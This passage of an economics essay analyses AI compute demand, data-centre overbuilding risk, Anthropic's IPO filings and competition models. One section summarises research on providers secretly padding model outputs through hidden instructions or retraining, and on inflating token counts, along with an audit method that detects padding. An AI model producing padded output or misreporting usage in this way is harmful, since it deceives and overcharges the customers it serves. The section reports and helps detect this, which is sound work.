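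Setup costs can delay this response. If connecting the invoices to the AI system costs $4,000, a price of 8 cents is still too high, because the company would gain only 2 cents per invoice, or $2,000 in total. At 5 cents it would gain $5,000, enough to cover the setup cost. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* summarises research arguing that such fixed costs can leave a task unautomated even when AI would do it more cheaply each time.

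Companies may also need to reorganise. Demirer and colleagues point out, in passages of their revised article quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*, that factories took a generation to rearrange their floors around electric motors. AI should spread faster, because companies can reach it over the internet without building new infrastructure. But a hospital that wants to use it for diagnosis still has to change its procedures, retrain staff and obtain regulatory approval. The long-run elasticity is therefore probably higher than the short-run estimates, but daily price differences cannot show by how much.

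### Why chat is not enough

In April 2025, Long (2025) argued in *A generational infrastructure buildout might hinge on AI agents*, an article for the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, that chatbots alone could not justify the data centres under construction. He estimated that if people sent chatbots as many queries as they send to search engines, about 5 trillion a year, these would bring in $27 billion a year at roughly half a cent each. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta expected to invest a combined $315 billion in 2025, much of it in AI.

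Long's estimate depends heavily on the length of a conversation. He assumes ten paragraphs of input and three of output, with 487 tokens per paragraph. At the prices he uses, such a query would cost about 2.7 cents, and 5 trillion of them would bring in $134 billion. His figure of half a cent per query fits paragraphs of about 100 tokens. Even $134 billion is well below the companies' planned investment for that year.

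Long also expected the cost of answering a query to keep falling, perhaps a thousandfold over ten years. Demand for chat is unlikely to grow nearly as much, because a person has to write each question and read the answer. The elasticity of demand is low once most people use chat.

Agents and reasoning models are less limited by people's time, since one instruction can start hours of work. Long speculated that future systems might process 1,000 times as many prompts, each with 1,000 times as much context, and could therefore need millions of times more compute. Quilici and colleagues report that lengthy agent tasks have since come to dominate inference traffic.

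### Companies object to their bills

Agents also produced bills that many companies were unwilling to keep paying. The businesses that used AI most heavily were spending about $7,500 per employee each month, according to data from the expense-management company Ramp (Landymore, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, June 2026). Some firms had encouraged heavy use. Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews.

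Both companies later dropped their leaderboards, and Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month after a senior executive said the productivity gains did not clearly justify the cost. Meta and AT&T also introduced limits, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing*. ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) reports that costs had also risen at other workplaces without a similar rise in productivity.

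Surveys suggest that the resistance extends beyond a few technology companies. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% reported that AI had reduced their costs by less than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites this result and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In October, *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’* (Kelly, 2026) reported that 89% of organisations surveyed by the software company Cloudera had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of token costs. That figure combines companies that abandoned projects, and so use less compute, with companies that redesigned them, perhaps by switching to a cheaper model.

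Token use can keep growing under a spending limit if prices fall. Suppose an employee always reaches Uber's $1,500 monthly limit. At $10 per million tokens, that buys 150 million tokens, and at $5 it buys 300 million. Spending stays the same, so the employee's elasticity is exactly one. If the price halved because each token needed half as much compute, the total compute used would also stay the same. Widespread limits like this would produce the pattern seen on OpenRouter in the autumn, when token use kept growing but spending did not.

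If existing customers' spending levels off, the owners of new data centres need revenue from new customers, or from new uses valuable enough for companies to raise their spending limits. In June, such revenue was still coming in on a large scale. Axios reported that Anthropic, which depends more on business customers than its rivals do, was on track for nearly $50 billion in annual revenue and its first profitable quarter, although some of those customers were trying to spend less.

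## Why a firm commits to capacity years ahead

Customers can change how many tokens they buy within days, but a data centre takes years to plan and build. A firm must therefore order capacity long before it knows how much it will sell. The fifth premise of the case for building is that ordering too little costs a firm more than ordering too much. Whether that is true depends mainly on what the firm can charge, what capacity costs, what it costs to run, and what idle chips are worth. Anthropic revealed some of this information in autumn 2026, when it prepared to sell shares to the public.

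### Ordering before demand is known

Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of its contracts for power and dedicated buildings run for 20 years.

A forecast can go badly wrong in that time. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later, about 12 times as much. If it had ordered enough capacity in 2025 for sales to grow fivefold, and revenue per chip had stayed the same, it could have served only about 41% of its actual sales. But if it had ordered for twelvefold growth and sales had only doubled, five-sixths of the capacity would have gone unused.

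EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that a shortage of compute could send customers to competitors, while too many commitments could leave the company without enough revenue to pay for them.

### Why idle chips are expensive

Most of the cost of inference is capital, which a firm pays for whether or not its chips are busy. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Electricity is a much smaller expense. If a new rack holds 72 chips and draws 120 to 250 kilowatts, and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each chip uses 17 to 35 cents of electricity an hour. Renting a Blackwell chip cost $6.62 to $8.92 an hour in early December, so electricity would be 2% to 5%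 of that price. Even at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its older chips, the same amount of electricity would be no more than about 17%.

The cost of each sale depends heavily on utilisation, the share of capacity that does useful or paid work. Suppose a unit of capacity costs $4 a year whether or not anyone uses it, plus $1 to run if a customer uses it all year. Each year of use then costs the firm $5 if the unit is always in use, but $9 if it is in use half the time, because the same $4 is spread over half as much use.

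| Utilisation | Capacity cost per unit sold | Running cost per unit sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4 | $1 | $5 |
| 80% | $5 | $1 | $6 |
| 50% | $8 | $1 | $9 |
| 40% | $10 | $1 | $11 |

At a price of $10, the firm breaks even when customers use about 44% of its capacity. At $6, they must use 80%. That is difficult when demand is much higher at some hours than at others, unless the firm runs other work on the chips at quiet times.

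### A rule for how much to build

Economists have a standard rule for decisions like this, known as the "newsvendor" rule after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will buy one. For data centres, it says to build until

chance that demand falls below capacity = (price − running cost − capacity cost) ÷ (price − running cost − salvage value)

The salvage value is what a unit of capacity is worth if no customer needs it. For example, a firm might rent the unit to someone else or use it for research.

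Suppose the price is $10, the running cost $1, the capacity cost $4 and the salvage value $1. If a customer needs an extra unit, the firm gains 10 − 1 − 4 = $5. If nobody does, it loses 4 − 1 = $3. The extra unit is worth building as long as $5 times the chance of selling it exceeds $3 times the chance of not selling it. Each further unit is less likely to sell, so the firm should stop when the chance of not selling reaches 5 ÷ (5 + 3), or 62.5%.

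A firm that follows the rule will therefore have idle chips more often than not. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, the firm should build 162.5 units, although average demand is only 150.

| Capacity (units) | Chance of idle chips | Average idle units | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0 | $500 |
| 150 | 50% | 12.5 | $650 |
| 162.5 | 62.5% | 19.5 | $656 |
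| 200 | 100% | 50 | $600 |

A firm that builds for the highest possible demand earns $56 less on average than it would at the best capacity, and one that builds for the lowest earns $156 less. Profit changes little near the best capacity, so a firm that builds for average demand loses only about 1%.

If idle chips can do valuable research, the salvage value might be $3 instead of $1. An unneeded unit then loses the firm only $1, and the rule gives 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, which means building 183 units. At a salvage value of $4 or more, the firm would never lose by adding capacity, because research alone would cover the cost of each unit even if customers didn't need it.

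Premise 5 is true whenever the rule gives more than 50%, because a missed sale then costs more than an idle unit. With a salvage value of $1, the price must be above $8 for this to hold. At $6 the rule gives only 25%, and at $5 or less the firm should not build at all. These prices are for a year's use of a unit of capacity, not for a token. A firm can cut its token prices and still earn as much per chip if each chip produces enough extra tokens.

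### Where the rule fails

The rule counts a missed sale as the loss of one year's profit. A customer who leaves during a shortage may never return, which strengthens the case for building. If that customer's future business is worth another $2, each missed sale costs $7 and the rule gives 70%. But a firm that runs short may be able to rent chips at the last minute. If it can always rent a unit for $7, it makes $2 on the sale instead of $5, so running short costs $3 per unit. That is the same as the cost of an idle unit, and the rule gives 50%.

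The rule also maximises average profit without accounting for the risk of bankruptcy. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 200 units, so that the rule gives a capacity of 125. The chance that demand is 20 units or fewer is 10%. If the firm sells 20 units, it earns $180 from customers after running costs and $105 from the idle units, but it owes $500. It needs another $215 from savings or lenders to survive. A firm without that money could build at most 53 units and still survive the same outcome.

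According to EconoTimes, Amodei said Anthropic takes a similar precaution by planning around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which growth would exceed about 90% of the time. A company that plans this way can still build much more capacity than that scenario requires if it has high enough profit margins or large enough cash reserves to pay its bills when growth is that slow.

The most serious problem is that the salvage value of chips depends on why they are idle. A firm that loses customers to a better model can rent its chips to other firms, but if demand falls across the industry, every firm has spare chips and rents collapse. The firm may not be able to use the chips for research either, because with falling revenue it may be unable to pay for the staff and electricity.

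A firm should therefore use the salvage value it expects when it has idle chips, rather than the one it sees during a boom. Suppose chips are worth $3 when only one firm has too many and nothing when all firms do, and the two cases are equally likely. The average is $1.50, so the rule gives 67%, and the firm in the earlier example should build 167 units. If it assumed $3, it would build 183.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

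A company files a registration document called an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026, and the company added its third-quarter accounts a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic* (Sacra) give the main figures.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
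|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Reports of Anthropic's results for the first half of the year differ because they measure profit differently. Rijo gives an operating loss of $693 million. Tully gives an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, which excludes employees' pay in shares and some other non-cash charges. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, mostly because notes that investors could convert into shares rose in value. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

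#### The price of ordering too little

Anthropic attributes its $567 million third-quarter loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations and $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term contracts. The short-term contracts made up about half of its compute bill for the quarter. Anthropic says this compute costs "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, but doesn't say how much more. If the premium was 13%, buying the same compute under multi-year contracts would have saved enough to eliminate the loss. If it was 50%, the saving would have been about $1.7 billion.

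Anthropic's third quarter is good evidence that a shortage can be expensive even for a firm that finds chips. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Anthropic was paying more for its extra compute while charging less for some of its output. Under the capacity rule, that combination weakens the case for building.

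Anthropic says it commits early because it needs the compute. In passages that Global Data Center Hub quotes, it says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs in the past. Anthropic is asking investors to fund its expansion, so it has an interest in describing demand this way, but the amount it paid for short-term compute supports the claim.

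#### Serving customers and developing models

The published figures don't clearly separate the cost of compute for training from the cost of compute for inference. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. He also gives $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure in research and development, which is more than the company's total compute and infrastructure expense of $8.9 billion, so it may include other research costs, such as salaries.

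If the $2.4 billion figure is right and all of it was for compute, serving customers took about 27% of the compute bill. Most of the rest probably went to research and training. Anthropic's contracts are therefore poor evidence that inference alone justifies new data centres.

The split also affects the capacity rule's result. First-half revenue was $16.3 billion, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent on serving customers. If idle chips are worth nothing and the serving cost includes electricity, the rule gives (6.8 − 1) ÷ 6.8, or 85%. If all compute counts as a cost of making sales, the third-quarter figure of $1.72 in revenue per dollar of cost gives only 42%.

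The higher figure is more useful for deciding whether to add a few chips, because serving another customer doesn't require training another model. The lower figure is a better guide to the whole business, because customers would soon leave if Anthropic stopped improving its models. Both figures use average revenue, but the last chips a company adds probably earn less than average. Premise 5 therefore looks strong for a small expansion of inference capacity but is uncertain for a very large one.

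### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Estimates of Anthropic's commitments vary widely because they count different contracts. Tully added up seven large agreements and worked out how much the company could not cancel. Kahn counted cloud services with and without chip leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) included an estimate for later purchases, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave a rounded total.

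| Total | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | Tully | The 70% of seven contracts, worth $630 billion, that Anthropic cannot cancel |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Future purchases of cloud computing |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion in signed agreements, plus $125–150 billion of extra capacity for 2028–2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing and chip leases |
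| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All compute commitments in the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including short-term contracts and leases that have not started |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | An update of the previous figure |

Forlini dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but Anthropic's commitments were much smaller then. According to Global Data Center Hub, it had about $55 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and $50 billion of leases that had not started. By the end of June 2026, the purchase commitments had grown to $266 billion and the leases to $321 billion, and agreements after June added about $245 billion. These categories overlap, so adding them does not give a reliable total. Anthropic's own figure of $900.9 billion is the best guide to the full amount, although some of that spending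 is less certain than the rest.

#### When the bills arrive

EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of the total is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and a cumulative $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Payments would therefore average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, then about $30 billion a year under the contracts signed so far.

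In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue. To pay $117 billion a year for compute at that ratio, it would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times its third-quarter rate. This is possible, since revenue grew by 47% in that quarter, but the company would have to keep growing quickly for some time.

#### Which contracts it can leave

Anthropic's commitments to the three largest cloud companies are hard to escape. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum spending of $121.3 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by 2033, and $110.0 billion with Amazon by 2036. These are take-or-pay commitments, so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft contract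 if Microsoft doesn't deliver the capacity.

Other agreements are more flexible. Forlini reports a series of deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes one SpaceX contract, worth $1.25 billion a month, that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. The right to cancel protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceX take the capacity away during a shortage.

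Anthropic can also commit to buildings before it commits to chips. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, it leases chips and places them in dedicated data centres that other companies operate. If a data centre costs $100 million, including $80 million for equipment, a company that secures the building first risks $20 million while it waits to see how demand develops, and it can then choose newer chips. But it still has to pay for an empty building, and some contracts already include the chips. Anthropic's five-year equipment leases require $125.2 billion in rent, excluding interest.

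The power contracts last much longer, at 20 years. Anthropic must cover fuel costs without an upper limit and make take-or-pay compute payments that rise each year. A developer can use such a contract to borrow money for a gas plant because it has a long-term customer, but Anthropic has to find work for four successive five-year generations of chips.

### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI's reported operating losses are larger than Anthropic's. Cape Fear Advisors puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, or $1.60 for each dollar of sales. For the first quarter of 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report that OpenAI had about $5.7 billion in revenue and an operating margin of around −122%, which implies a loss of about $7 billion. Anthropic's operating loss that quarter was about $1.7 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion.

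The two companies may define their costs differently, and Augment warns that the figures may not be comparable. But a company with losses of this size must rely on investors to pay for new capacity. Even if the capacity rule favoured a large expansion, OpenAI could carry it out only while investors were willing to cover its losses.

It is safer for the large cloud companies to build ahead of demand because they have other profitable businesses and can rent their chips to many kinds of customer. Their spending has grown accordingly. Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers would spend $770 billion in 2026, more than twice what Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta expected to invest in 2025.

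Cloud companies also have signed orders to fill. Sean reports that at the end of September, Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion in contracts for services it had yet to provide. Amazon had also signed $165 billion of leases that had not started. Microsoft's latest capital spending fell short of $50 billion, and it told investors that some of the chip capacity it rents from others was arriving late. Delay concerns these companies as much as demand does, because they can't collect revenue for capacity they haven't delivered.

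Signed orders are stronger evidence than forecasts, but they are only as reliable as the customers who signed them. Anthropic's minimum commitment is about 19% of Amazon's backlog. If Anthropic's customers spent less, Anthropic would still owe Amazon that minimum, and Amazon would still owe rent to its landlords.

### Is this overbuilding?

#### Customers who can leave

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use. Kahn reports that many of them can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. According to Sacra, at the end of September customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, about a fifth of what Anthropic must pay suppliers within a year. The five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

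So far, though, customers have stayed, and by September existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. The number who spend at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900. Anthropic is also offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year contracts with minimum payments. These are signs of strong demand, but they come from a boom, and customers whose spending rose this fast can also cut it quickly.

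Anthropic has enough cash that it could adjust to a pause in growth, but not survive several years without any. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised another $81.3 billion in its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its money would last until about the middle of 2030 if revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, other costs stayed at about $23 billion, and the company paid every commitment on schedule and signed no new ones.

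#### Chips that lose value

Newer chips do more work for the same money, so older ones may lose their value before they wear out. If the whole $770 billion went to data centres, with 80% for equipment that lasts five years and the rest for buildings that last 20, depreciation would be about $131 billion a year. If the equipment lasted only three years, it would be $213 billion. A company that assumes the longer life reports higher profits today but may face a large loss later.

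Falling token prices add to the problem. If better algorithms let a chip do three times as many tasks a year later, but the price of each task falls five- to tenfold, the chip earns only 30% to 60% as much from the same kind of work. It keeps its value only if customers use it for new, higher-priced work.

Older chips seem to have kept earning rent so far. The H200, from the generation before Blackwell, still rented for about $6.53 an hour in late 2026. An old chip can remain useful for smaller models or less urgent work. But these rents come from a period when up-to-date chips were scarce, so they are weak evidence of what a five-year-old chip would earn in a glut.

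#### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money for new capacity comes from the companies that sell it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. Forlini also lists potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure: $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors describes one arrangement in which a separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

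When a chip supplier invests in its own customers, demand can look stronger than it is. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $10 billion in sales although no outside buyer has paid for anything. If the customer fails, the supplier loses its investment and any future sales to that customer.

Anthropic's customers paid $33 billion for its services in the first nine months of 2026, and its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash. Some of these customers are also its suppliers, but no single customer provided more than a tenth of its revenue, so suppliers are not creating most of its demand. Supplier financing does let Anthropic make larger commitments than it could easily support alone, and it spreads the losses if demand disappoints. In that case, a guarantee from Broadcom would protect lenders, but the chips would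 still be idle.

#### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more doubtful during the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political obstacles to data centres (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

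Share prices reflect what investors expect and what return they demand, so a fall doesn't prove that data centres are empty. Investors were still willing to fund a company they considered strong. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares ended their first day at just over $97 while American indexes were at seven-month lows. A 17% gain to that price implies an offer price of about $83, above the $70 to $78 range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

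Lower share prices can still affect how much firms build, because they make it more expensive to raise money. A company worth $1.5 trillion can raise $81.3 billion by selling shares worth about 5% of the company. If its value halves, it must sell about 11% to raise the same amount. OpenAI is more exposed to this than the cloud companies, which can pay for much of their construction with profits from their other businesses.

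A general fall in confidence could also reduce the salvage value of chips. If investors stopped funding AI start-ups, some of the firms most likely to rent spare capacity would disappear just as the large developers found it harder to borrow. A developer that had counted on renting out its idle chips and raising more money could then do neither. By early December this had not happened on a large scale. Some start-ups were subletting spare servers, but rents for Blackwell chips were still well above their summer level.

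## How rivalry changes the compute sold and the capacity built

The capacity rule for a single firm takes the price and likely demand as given, but both depend partly on competitors. The sixth premise of the case for building is that competitors leave a firm little choice. This premise covers two decisions that rivalry can affect differently. A provider can change overnight how much compute it uses for each answer, but it must decide a year or more ahead how many chips to order.

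### How much compute to use for an answer

In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco and colleagues model several providers competing for the same kind of task. Each provider runs its own model and chooses how much compute to use. Customers pick the provider whose answer is worth the most to them after subtracting its price. The researchers assume that a provider earns more profit on an answer when it uses more compute, as it would if it charged a fixed percentage markup on its costs.

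In the paper's example, two providers each offer a low-compute and a high-compute mode. Both providers charge 25% more than their costs, and the customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

| | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Customer's gain | Provider's profit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| Provider 1, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
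| Provider 2, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 | $0.50 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

Provider 1 wins the customer in either mode, because Provider 2 can offer a gain of only 38 cents. Provider 1 therefore chooses the high mode, which quadruples its profit. The customer gets a more accurate answer but loses 54 cents, while Provider 1 gains 19 cents, so the total benefit falls by 35 cents.

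The same thing happens with any number of providers if customers always choose the best offer. The strongest provider uses as much compute as it can while leaving customers better off than its rivals could. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no provider gains by changing only its own choice.

In this model, excess compute comes from weak competition. If Provider 2 could offer the customer a gain of 60 cents, Provider 1 would lose the sale in its high mode and would have to switch to its low mode. Competition can also raise compute when providers use too little, because a little extra reasoning often adds more value to an answer than it costs.

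Provider 1 chooses the wasteful high mode only because its markup is fixed, which makes using more compute its only way to charge more. If it could set any price, it could charge about $1.02 in low mode and still beat Provider 2's offer. Its profit would then be 77 cents, compared with at most 42 cents in high mode.

#### An auction as a remedy

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction that breaks the link between compute and profit. A customer submits sample questions, and each provider bids a level of quality and a price. The platform picks the bid with the largest gap between the answer's value and its price, and pays the winner the value of its answer minus the runner-up's gap. Because this payment doesn't depend on the winner's own price, a provider does best by bidding its true cost and choosing the compute level at which the answer's value most exceeds that cost.

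In the example, Provider 2 would bid its cost of 50 cents for an answer worth $1, offering the customer a gain of 50 cents. Provider 1 would win in low mode with an answer worth $1.40 and receive 90 cents. The total benefit would return to $1.15, but the customer's gain would fall from 55 cents under the current system to 50 cents, while Provider 1's profit would rise from 25 to 65 cents. An efficient auction doesn't necessarily help customers if the best provider has no close rival.

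The auction also needs a reliable measure of quality, which is easier to get for code than for essays. The researchers acknowledge that providers could collude.

#### How large is the waste?

The researchers simulated these markets with small open-weight models. In one simulation, nine providers ran Llama and Qwen models that don't reason at length. Each provider could generate between one and 64 answers to a question and use another model to pick the best. In the other, three providers ran small reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They took token prices from real providers but assumed the 25% markup and the value of a correct answer.

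On a set of school mathematics problems, the best possible total benefit was 19% higher than at equilibrium for the models without long reasoning. The auction cut the number of answers generated per question from 16 to two and the price by about three-quarters. For the reasoning models, the inefficiency was only about 0.6%.

The 19% figure is therefore poor evidence of waste in reasoning models, but the 0.6% figure may be too low for commercial ones. The researchers couldn't control how long their models reasoned, so they generated 32 answers to each question and sorted them into five groups by length. A commercial provider can get much longer reasoning than this natural variation covers, either by training the model to reason for longer or by giving it a much larger budget.

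### When more compute means less profit

The assumption that profit rises with compute is most plausible when a provider charges by the token and has spare chips, but it is weaker in several common situations.

Some customers choose the effort level, as OpenAI's interface allows. They can test whether "high" gives better answers than "low" and pay only for what helps. But the provider decides how many tokens each setting uses and which setting is the default. Customers who never change the default have little protection, and even those who do must run tests to learn what each setting is worth.

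A flat-rate subscription reverses the incentive, because the provider wants to use as little compute as it can without losing the subscriber. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that software developers usually pay by the token, while users of chatbots and office assistants often pay a monthly fee. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 400 questions in that time. If each answer costs the provider 1 cent, the provider keeps $16. If longer reasoning raises the cost to 4 cents, it keeps $4.

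A strong competitor therefore discourages a provider from using too much compute when customers pay by the token, and from using too little when they pay a flat fee. A shift in sales from one payment system to the other could change the demand for chips even if people asked the same questions.

A shortage of chips also weakens a provider's incentive to use more compute per answer. Suppose a provider can generate a million tokens a second and sells them all at $10 per million. It earns $10 a second whether it writes 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens or 250 answers of 4,000 tokens. The longer answers bring in no extra money and force the provider to turn away 750 customers a second.

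A provider with idle chips has a much stronger incentive to lengthen its answers than a 25% markup suggests, because it has already paid for the hardware and extra tokens cost it little more than electricity. If running costs are a tenth of the price, the provider keeps 90 cents of each additional dollar of token sales. Overbuilding therefore strengthens the incentive, and the longer answers could keep enough chips busy to hide a lack of customers.

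### Padding the bill

A dishonest provider could go further and add text that customers never wanted. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this secretly. The simplest adds a hidden instruction asking the model for more detail, and the most elaborate retrains it to write at length. On four open-weight models, every method made answers more than ten times as long on average. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points, so customers might not notice the padding from the quality of the results.

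The researchers also developed a way to detect padding. An auditor sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. A model that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them, so the request has a smaller effect. In laboratory tests, the method raised false alarms in fewer than 2% of audits on average.

Chen and colleagues audited 15 third-party services that offered OpenAI's models, and seven showed signs of padding. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove any of them did it deliberately. Six of the seven only just reached the threshold for an alarm. The audit flagged seven of the ten services that offered versions of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6, but none of the four that offered the older GPT-4o mini. Newer models may respond differently to the audit, which the researchers calibrated on other models. However, three services with the newer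 models passed, so the choice of model can't easily explain every alarm.

Providers can also misreport how many tokens they generated. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, so a provider could bill for a split with more tokens than its model produced. In tests on one small Llama model, *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) found that a provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% without raising suspicion under the settings most favourable to it, but by only 0.28% under the least favourable. Finding a plausible longer split takes some computation, so overcharging doesn't always increase profit.

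Of these two kinds of cheating, only padding increases the need for chips, because it uses real computing power. False reporting only raises the customer's bill. Hidden reasoning tokens are especially hard to check because customers can't read them to judge whether they were useful. The audit of the 15 services covered only visible text.

### Building first and setting prices later

How many chips rival firms build depends on how the firms compete once the chips are running. The nineteenth-century economist Joseph Bertrand described firms that set prices and then produce whatever customers order. If two firms make the same product at the same cost, each undercuts the other until the price falls to cost. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's earlier model, firms choose quantities and the market sets the price, which leaves them with a profit.

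Data centre firms build capacity first and compete on price later. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983) showed in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* that two firms that compete this way end up with the quantities and prices of Cournot's model, even though they are free to undercut each other.

Suppose the price that customers will pay is 100 minus the total quantity sold, and each unit of capacity costs 10. If a rival builds y units and a firm builds x, the firm's profit is

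(100 − x − y − 10) × x.

This is highest when x = (90 − y) ÷ 2. If both firms follow this rule, each builds 30 units and the price is 40. Cournot's formula gives the results for other numbers of firms.

| Firms | Capacity per firm | Total capacity | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 2,025 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 900 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 67.5 | 32.5 | 506 |
| Very many | close to 0 | 90 | 10 | close to 0 |

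Two firms with 30 units each have no reason to start a price war, because both already sell everything they can make at a price of 40. Cutting the price would attract customers they couldn't serve. A firm would also lose revenue by raising its price, since at 45 it would sell only 25 units and earn 1,125, compared with 1,200 at 40.

Total capacity rises with competition because each firm ignores the harm it does to the others. Suppose two firms agreed to build 22.5 units each, since a total of 45 maximizes their combined profit. If one then built an extra unit, the price would fall from 55 to 54. That firm would gain 21.5 after paying for the unit and earning less on its existing ones, but its rival would lose 22.5. Both firms have the same incentive to build more, so the agreement is hard to keep.

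Each firm nevertheless builds less when it has more rivals. A firm should build 35 units if it expects its rival to build 20, but only 30 if it expects its rival to build 30. In this model, rivalry raises the industry's capacity, but no firm has to match its competitors.

If firms build too much capacity, their prices don't settle. Suppose each builds 45 units. Selling all 90 would require a price of 10, but either firm could earn more by raising its price and serving the customers its rival couldn't. The other would then raise its price too, until undercutting became worthwhile again. In Kreps and Scheinkman's model, both firms vary their prices unpredictably, between about 17 and 27.5 in this example, and often leave some capacity idle. Each earns an average profit of about 306, about a third of what it would have earned if both had built 30.

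#### How well the model fits AI

The model fits AI in some important ways. Capacity takes time to build and accounts for most of the cost of inference, while providers can change token prices in a day. Kreps and Scheinkman found that capacity doesn't need to be the largest cost for the model to apply, as long as each additional unit of capacity costs something.

But they proved the result only for two identical firms selling identical products, with known demand. They also assumed that the customers who value the product most buy first from the cheaper firm, and warned that other assumptions could change the result. *On the Relationship Between Quantity Precommitment and Cournot Games* extends a similar result to more firms and to different products, but only under certain conditions. The assumption of known demand is a more serious problem, since Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a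 year.

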